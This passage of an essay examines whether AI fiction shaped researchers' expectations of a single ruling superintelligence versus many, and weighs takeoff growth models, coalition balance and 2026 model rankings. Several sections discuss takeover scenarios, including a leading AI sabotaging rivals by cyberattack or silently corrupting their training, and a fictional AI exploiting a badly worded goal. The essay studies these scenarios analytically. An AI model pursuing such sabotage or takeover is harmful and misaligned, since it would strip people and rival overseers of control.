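Musk's company SpaceX has also used the names of Culture ships for the floating platforms where its rockets land, though Boucher and McAvan say the rockets themselves have the names. Their abstract lists Altman among those who have declared a preference for Banks, but the evidence they give for him is what other people have written about OpenAI.

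None of these statements is about the Culture having many Minds. Musk comes closest, since an anarchist presumably wants no ruler, but he was describing his politics. Hassabis recommends the books as a picture of how the universe might look once people have built AI and are living alongside it, which would be equally true of a universe with one well-behaved machine. Amodei concludes from *The Player of Games* that the Culture's values are a winning strategy. In the novel, a man from the Culture enters the contest that a brutal empire uses to choose its ruler, and does better than people who have spent their lives in a society built on domination. Amodei's conclusion might be encouraging for a world with several powers, but he could draw the same lesson if one Mind ran the Culture.

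Even the critics tend to overlook that there are many Minds. Boucher and McAvan object that the novels make it seem normal for superintelligent systems to govern on everybody's behalf, with no room for democratic politics. They treat the Minds as a single government, though much of *Excession* is about Minds plotting against each other.

The executives' enthusiasm may also be more a result of their plans than a cause. Boucher and McAvan describe Banks's novels as ready-made ideology that a company can use to explain and justify the future it is working towards, and they don't think Silicon Valley's leaders are simply trying to make fiction come true. They quote Stross, who thinks the billionaires have mistaken cautionary tales for a road map. Hassabis's word "formative" is the best evidence that the books came first, but he doesn't seem to have said which of his beliefs they formed. Only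 some of these people have much to do with alignment research, so the reading of someone like Bezos is weak evidence about what safety researchers expect.

### Asking the researchers

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard, in *What AI researchers read*, interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about what they read for pleasure. From the interviews and earlier evidence, they identified six areas in which literature plays a part in the field. It can affect whether people enter the field and what they choose to research. It helps them form communities and explain their work to the public, and it affects how they think about ethics and imagine the future of technology and society.

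This testimony was collected more systematically than mailing-list recollections, and it supports the view that fiction affects people's interest in AI. Polarity isn't one of the study's six areas, though it could come up under imagining the future. The study was also a pilot, and its subjects were AI researchers in general, not people working on alignment. An influence could easily go unmentioned in twenty interviews. If none of twenty randomly chosen researchers mentioned a particular novel, it could still have influenced as many as 14 per cent of the field, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

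Another approach is to study one person in depth. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) used the papers of AI pioneer Herbert Simon to trace how literature influenced him, and notes that scholars have paid less attention to this kind of influence than to how fiction portrays AI. A historian might be able to do the same for the alignment community, whose members have been arguing in public, in dated messages, since the 1990s. The historian could compare what a person wrote about whether there would be one superintelligence or many before and after reading Vinge or Banks.

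Claims about the influence of Vinge, Banks and Iceman rest on testimony and quotation, not on a survey linking reading them to views on polarity. Such a survey would have to ask alignment researchers which of these works they had read, when, and how likely they thought a singleton was. If, say, 60 per cent of those who had read *Friendship is Optimal* expected a singleton, against 40 per cent of the rest, the story might have caused the difference. But so might LessWrong, where people are likely to come across both the story and Yudkowsky's arguments.

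An experiment could separate the two. Researchers could randomly assign people to read *Friendship is Optimal*, a Culture novel, or something with no AI in it, and ask for their forecasts before reading, just after, and six months later. This would measure how a story affects adults who read it for a study, but it would be much weaker evidence of how a book found in a library affects what a teenager decides to do with his life.

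## Do the lessons people draw from these stories hold up?

Even if a story did change what someone expects from AI, the new expectation might be right. A reader of *Friendship is Optimal* could conclude that the first superintelligence will take everything, and a reader of Banks could conclude that many superintelligences will keep each other in order. Both beliefs need support from outside the stories, and both have some, even though they conflict.

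### Why a vivid story isn't evidence

Yudkowsky named the mistake of treating fiction as evidence "generalization from fictional evidence." He first used the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complained that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people answered with the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They didn't think the films were true, but they cited the nuclear war AI caused in *The Terminator* as though it had happened on another planet and Earth could learn from it.

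His main objection is that a novelist, unlike a forecaster, can't assign probabilities to many outcomes. He makes fun of the idea with a hero who boards an alien ship with a 30 per cent probability of carrying a titanium sword, 20 per cent a crowbar and 45 per cent a black discus from Stonehenge. A real author has to choose one, and makes hundreds of such choices by the last page. Readers then refer to all of them by one short name, such as "the Culture".

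The details a good novelist adds make a story seem likelier than it is, because each one makes the story more convincing but less probable. Suppose a plot needs eight separate things to be true about AI, and each has a generous 80 per cent chance, independently of the others. The probability that all eight are true is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent.

Yudkowsky also thinks that people who start from a story skip most of the work of narrowing down the possible futures. If each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, picking out a future as specific as *The Matrix* might take a hundred bits. Someone who starts by asking whether that future will happen has assumed about ninety-eight of them. Whether the future has one ruler or several is a much less specific question, since many different futures fit each answer. So the fallacy is less of a problem for that question than for ideas about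 how either outcome would come about.

Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In an argument about whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, somebody cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has such technology and doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a person who didn't exist. He could properly say only that Vinge chose to write the character that way, for reasons that may or may not have included his honest forecast.

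That suggests that a fair way to use a novel is to ask what its author expected. By that test, the four main works offer little evidence. Williams doubts that physics would be as convenient for real machines as it is for Prime Intellect, Iceman no longer stands by his story as a forecast, and Vinge predicted nearly the opposite of his Zones. Only Banks argued in his own voice for something like his ending, and his argument applies only to minds that can get bored.

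Fiction is better for finding loopholes in rules. Hanna's rule about consent looks sensible until CelestAI follows it to the letter, and a reader can see the loophole without knowing how likely an AI like CelestAI is. One invented case is enough to show that a loophole exists, just as a lawyer can test a contract against a hypothetical dispute. The lessons about badly worded goals in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* and *Friendship is Optimal* therefore hold up fairly well, but they aren't evidence of how many superintelligent machines there will be.

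### How a plot chooses its ending

The essay borrows an example from Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct and nothing replaces it. That ending may be much more likely than heroes beating an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Writers filter out endings about polarity for similar reasons.

How one of these stories ends can depend on how many books the author means to write and have nothing to do with AI. A single ruler suits a standalone story because it gives the other characters somebody to argue with, and the story can stop once it controls everything. Having several superintelligences leaves more room for sequels. Banks kept the Culture going for twenty-five years, which would have been harder if a Mind had taken over the galaxy in the first book. Both of the main works with a singleton are self-contained, and both of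 the multipolar ones are series. But four works are too few to establish a pattern, and Stross did write a sequel set under a single superintelligence, the Eschaton.

Plots also need people to matter. Caroline talks Prime Intellect into a breakdown, and Pham Nuwen sets off the one device that can stop the Blight. Each superintelligence has a weak point that a human being can reach, because otherwise there would be no climax. The hope that somebody will find a way to stop a machine that has gone wrong is therefore the lesson to trust least. (*Friendship is Optimal* is the exception, which may be why it disturbs people.)

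Science fiction writers rarely write about uneventful futures, so a reader who knew the subject only from novels would rarely think of them. For example, AI might improve for another ten years and then level off, or five companies might sell nearly the same superintelligence for fifty years while a treaty committee meets every year. Both of these futures would be multipolar.

### What could replace the magic?

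Each of the main works relies on something that may not exist, so it's worth asking what could do the same job.

| Work | What the ending needs | What might do the same job | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | Instant control of matter | A cyberattack that cripples every rival project | The rivals have AI to defend them |
| *Friendship is Optimal* | Almost unlimited persuasion | Political influence, or hiring away rivals' staff | It may take longer than the lead lasts |
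| The Culture series | Minds that find conquest dull | Training that reliably produces such values | A single powerful exception could be enough |
| The Zones of Thought novels | Physics that caps intelligence | Diminishing returns, slow construction, the speed of light | They may slow the leader without stopping it |

Prime Intellect's power over matter decides the outcome because nobody has time to respond. The AI researcher Beren Millidge looks for realistic substitutes in his essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), and thinks the quickest would be a cyberattack. A leading AI that got into a competitor's computers could delete the competing model, or plant small errors that spoil its training without anyone noticing. Defenders generally have the advantage in computer security, but he suspects a superintelligence would be very good at attacking. A biological weapon aimed at the competitors'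 staff might take weeks or months.

Construction would be far slower than in the novel, where Prime Intellect fills its first block of silicon in fifteen minutes. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates that a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years to build and a chip factory 2.5 to 6.5 years. Advanced AI would presumably speed up building work, but some steps, such as waiting for concrete to set, would still take time.

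Persuasion has a similar problem. Millidge doubts that an AI only months ahead of its competitors could win enough political power to ban them, since elections are held every few years. Making enough money to buy up all the computing power would probably also take too long. CelestAI has years because no competitor is close. Persuasion on that scale could help a machine keep a long lead, but the story doesn't show that persuasion could create one.

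In a real AI, the closest equivalent to a Mind's boredom with ruling is whatever values the AI has after training. No one on Earth has the Culture's thousands of years of practice at designing minds that don't want to rule.

Real physics does limit a single mind a little, because signals take time to travel. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, considers a Dyson sphere, a shell of machinery around a star that collects its energy. If the whole sphere were one mind, it might have only one thought every few minutes. A probe at Alpha Centauri would wait more than eight years for an answer from home, so it would have to think for itself. Its values might drift over time, and a single ruling mind could then become two with different values.

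The speed of light is a much weaker barrier than Vinge's. It might stop one mind from running a galaxy, but it would do little to stop one from running Earth, because light crosses a distance equal to the planet's diameter in about a twenty-fifth of a second.

### What is a month's lead worth?

Much of the disagreement comes down to how a small lead changes over time. Here is an illustration, with made-up numbers. Two projects improve according to the same law:

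*dx/dt = xᵖ*

Here *x* is a project's ability, *t* is time in months, and *p* is how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. One project is a month ahead, so the other always reaches the leader's present level exactly one month later. But the amount the leader can do in that month changes.

| Value of *p* | Kind of growth | Leader's ability divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Explosive, heading for a limit on a fixed date | 1.1 when the leader is 10 months from its limit, 2 at 1 month, 11 at 0.1 month |
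| 1 | Exponential | 2.72 throughout |
| 1/2 | Slower and slower in percentage terms | 1.21 at month 10, 1.02 at month 100 |

With *p* = 2, the solution is *x* = 1/*r*, where *r* is the number of months until *x* becomes infinite. The follower has *r* + 1 months left, so the ratio of the leader's *x* to the follower's is (*r* + 1)/*r*. No real machine becomes infinitely able, so the law must fail at some point, and the leader might be far ahead or barely ahead by then.

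With *p* = 1, ability grows as *eᵗ*, so a leader one month ahead is always *e*, or about 2.72, times as able as the follower. With *p* = 1/2 and a start from zero, ability grows as *t*²/4. When the follower is at ten months and the leader at eleven, their abilities are 25 and 30.25. Ninety months later they are 2,500 and 2,550.25. The gap has grown from 5.25 to 50.25, but the leader's advantage has shrunk from 21 per cent to 2 per cent, which would probably matter little in a fight.

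The stories differ partly in which case they assume. Prime Intellect is the explosive case, played out in one afternoon. The Culture is closer to *p* = 1/2, since its technology is so mature that a ship with a month's start would gain almost nothing. *Accelerando* fits *p* = 1 almost exactly. Its computing power doubles every seven and a half months, so a month's lead is worth about 10 per cent. Vinge in effect lets *p* depend on where in the galaxy a mind lives. CelestAI doesn't fit any of these cases neatly, because it holds its rivals back instead of just outrunning them.

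A fixed ratio can still be huge. Millidge's essay compares the lead with the time an AI needs to double its ability. If doubling takes six months, a one-month lead makes the leading AI about 12 per cent more capable, but if doubling takes a day, a thirty-day lead makes it about a billion times more capable. Yudkowsky's early writing assumed doubling times of seconds to hours. Millidge thinks this came from imagining a machine that thinks at the speed of a processor's clock, whereas present systems think millions of times more slowly, and training a successor commonly takes three to six months.

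Millidge thinks the circumstantial evidence favours *p* below one. AI developers have had to double the resources they put into training for each equal step of improvement. On the other hand, computing power grew exponentially for decades under Moore's law, apparently without investment growing as fast the whole time. And an AI that could learn new skills as it worked, as people do, could improve without waiting months for a successor. He therefore leans only weakly against a very fast takeoff.

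Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the *p* = 2 law to national economies. The American economy is now about eight times the size of the British one, and that ratio would hold if both grew exponentially at the same rate. If growth became explosive, the gap would widen until the bigger economy produced nearly everything. But a country with a quarter of world output couldn't outgrow the rest this way if the others traded among themselves, because together they'd be the bigger economy. It would need more than half of world output, either alone or with allies.

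The better objection is that everyone else can copy the discoveries the leader has to make. Forethought notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on American training methods, and that OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

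Copying might not keep up with a very fast leader, though, because leaks and spies work at human speed. If a project made a year's progress every week, a spy who needed a month to get the plans out would deliver them about four years out of date.

Sytsma built a more detailed model of two competing economies, with separate gaps in AI quality, in how widely each has deployed AI, and in hardware. The follower caught up in about 20 to 24 per cent of the simulated runs. In the rest, the gap kept widening. Depending on the set-up, 39 to 62 per cent of all runs ended with the leader at least a hundred times richer than the follower after twenty years. A longer head start made such extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often the follower caught up.

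Those percentages aren't probabilities, because Sytsma drew the model's settings evenly from very wide ranges, and there is no historical evidence for several of them. In the diverging runs that fell short of a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after twenty years. About 4 per cent of the hundredfold gaps appeared without AI progress speeding up further AI progress, mostly because the leader kept investing its extra income in hardware. A slow economic takeover without an intelligence explosion is therefore possible in the model, though rare.

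### Would a single ruler hold together?

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, a 2023 magazine essay, argues that even if one machine became dominant, it wouldn't matter much, because such a singleton would fall apart. The essay opens with Sam Altman explaining in 2019 that OpenAI had to cap its investors' profits because it could "maybe capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". (The light cone is everything a signal sent from Earth could ever reach.) The essay calls this picture obviously inspired by science fiction, but takes it seriously.

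The essay argues that nothing we know of stays unified. People change their minds and governments split into factions. They unite mainly against outside resistance, which a singleton does not face. Its parts would need their own information and resources and would develop their own interests, until its data centres on the two American coasts were in something like an armed dispute.

A ruler that changes the world enough will also find that the ideas in its goals no longer fit, as Palladium thinks has happened to the eighteenth-century idea of liberty in America. Prime Intellect, for example, gives people so much freedom to remake themselves that it can no longer tell who is human. But the story only illustrates the problem and doesn't show that it would happen, since Williams could have written a clearer definition of "human" into chapter 7.

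The Palladium essay supports this with mathematics. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, spent years looking for a design for an AI that would provably keep its goals and cooperate with its own copies, and didn't find one. The essay connects the failure to results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself. That seems too quick, because failing to prove that an AI will keep its goals and cooperate with its copies doesn't prove that it won't. Mathematicians can't prove from within arithmetic that arithmetic is consistent, but people use it every day without trouble.

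The comparison with human institutions is also doubtful. Millidge asks in his talk why the pharaohs never ruled the world. Each conquest gave a pharaoh more resources for the next, but he had to send a general, who might try to take the throne. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Unlike a general, the copy would start out with exactly the same goals as the original, though its goals might drift, especially if it were far away.

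Even if Palladium is right in the long run, the break-up could take a very long time. Prime Intellect lasts nearly six hundred years, and by then it has shut down four hundred inhabited worlds. A break-up wouldn't necessarily help people either. Palladium accepts that the future may be incompatible with natural humanity and expects a jungle of competing machines. The comfort it offers is that the process that made us is good, which the essay itself calls a religious position.

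### Would many rulers stay many?

Millidge calls the two futures AI monotheism and AI polytheism, and thinks polytheism is more likely. His best argument comes from strategy games like *Civilization*, in which a bigger empire earns more and so grows faster. A good player soon becomes unstoppable against the computer, but rarely against other people, who can see this coming and gang up on whoever is ahead. A leading AI might likewise be stronger than any single rival but not stronger than all of them combined.

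The growth illustration shows when a coalition works. If strengths simply add up, three followers can beat a leader 2.72 times as able as each of them, but it takes twelve to beat a leader 11 times as able. A coalition is therefore a good defence if growth is exponential or slower, but a poor one in the last days of an explosion. It also has to form in time, and no coalition forms against CelestAI.

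His essay draws two odd conclusions from this. Security strong enough to stop a dangerous AI from sabotaging its rivals would also stop a friendly AI from sabotaging dangerous rivals. Anyone who fears a singleton has a reason to race even with no hope of winning, because a close second leaves the winner less time to take over. But the race would also leave everyone less time to make their AI safe.

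Millidge disagrees with people who expect competition among AIs to destroy everything but the drive to compete. His example is plankton, which have competed fiercely for a very long time without one species replacing the rest, because when a species spreads, others do well by specialising against it. He also argues that competition produced human friendship and fairness, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't.

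Several commenters on the talk weren't convinced. One replied that people are kind mainly to others of about the same power, and that humans' treatment of other animals is not encouraging. Another distinguished caring about a friend from cooperating only for personal advantage, because someone who does the latter will stop once they no longer benefit. Millidge largely agreed that competition can produce good values but doesn't guarantee them, and that cooperation among AIs might leave humans out.

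Rough equality might keep the Culture's Minds polite to each other, but it doesn't explain why they are kind to people, who are nowhere near their equals. They are kind because Banks gave them decent characters. A real multipolar world could have the same balance of power without the kindness, which is a serious problem for anyone who takes comfort from the Culture.

It might not keep the balance either. Suppose there is a small, constant chance each year that one power defeats the rest. That chance would have to be no more than about one in 13,000 for the Culture to have at least even odds of lasting nine thousand years. Millidge admits that everything may end in a singleton, because many powers can become one and he sees no way back. Palladium argues that there is always a way back. If they're both partly right, the world might alternate between competition and a single ruler. Nobody knows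 how long either would last, but if periods of competition averaged a thousand years and rulers lasted a hundred, one ruler would be in sole charge about 9 per cent of the time. If rulers lasted ten thousand years, it would be 91 per cent.

Many AIs could also become one without a war. They could exchange thoughts directly, inspect each other's workings, and even merge. A commenter gives the example of a mind that wants paperclips and has 99 per cent of the bargaining power, and another that wants staples and has 1 per cent. They could combine into a single mind that cares about both in that proportion, and each might expect to do better than by fighting. Colossus and Guardian reach a similar settlement in Jones's novel, but the story isn't evidence that real AIs would merge.

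Palladium doubts that AIs could ever trust one another this far, even if they could read each other's code, because of the same theorems about self-reference. But another commenter on the talk points to a paper Yudkowsky co-wrote on programs that manage to cooperate. The commenter's larger point is that the number of minds may not matter to anyone outside the group, just as a town's residents behave much like one organism to a wild animal that wanders in.

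The coordination problems on Bostrom's list, such as arms races, could also lead AIs to form a singleton. He offered these problems as reasons to want one, but AIs would suffer from them too. The more their rivalry harmed them, the more they would gain from an authority that could enforce a truce, and an authority strong enough to overrule all of them would be a singleton. Millidge hopes that a merged mind would have to offer terms that many others could accept, so its values might be broader than those of a machine that won by force. Humans would benefit only if they had something to bargain with when the merged mind formed.

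### How close is the race now?

In late 2026 no laboratory has anything like Prime Intellect's lead. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched a new version of its overall index on 27 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second with 57, and Google's best model scored 50. Six models led at least one of the nine tests. Among models that developers have released for download or plan to, the best was 12 points behind Opus 5.5.

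Three weeks later the order had changed. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third with a score of 60. Google's best score had risen ten points since October. The winner also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2 on a benchmark focused on commercially valuable fields such as chip design and finance.

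Leads have become shorter as well. Epoch AI, a research group, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable model for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models held the top spot between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. These figures slightly exaggerate the turnover, because a company replacing its own best model counts as a change, and some differences between models are too small to be sure about.

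These rankings mostly cover models that outsiders can use. Epoch's data, for example, include an unreleased Google system for mathematics but no score for it. A laboratory that was gaining a large lead might well keep its best model private, and its public models would then look no further ahead than usual. The scores also can't be used in the growth law, because nobody knows how much real ability a point on an index represents.

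The close race is evidence against the way both singleton stories begin, with one machine that has no serious competitor. It is much weaker evidence of how the race will end. Millidge notices that people tended to expect a single winner when OpenAI was years ahead, and began to expect many AIs once several companies had caught up. But the single-winner theory also predicts a close race, because everyone who believes it has a reason to compete.

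If improvement is explosive, a seven-week lead would make the leader only twice as able as its rival seven weeks before the limit, but fifty times as able on the last day. Early on, a lead that will grow explosively can even be smaller than one that will fade. In the illustration with a one-month lead, the explosive leader is 10 per cent ahead with ten months to go, while the leader whose advantage will fade is 21 per cent ahead at month ten. Sytsma suggests watching the feedback rather than the gap: how fast companies are deploying AI, how much of the proceeds they put into hardware, and how much their models improve from being used.
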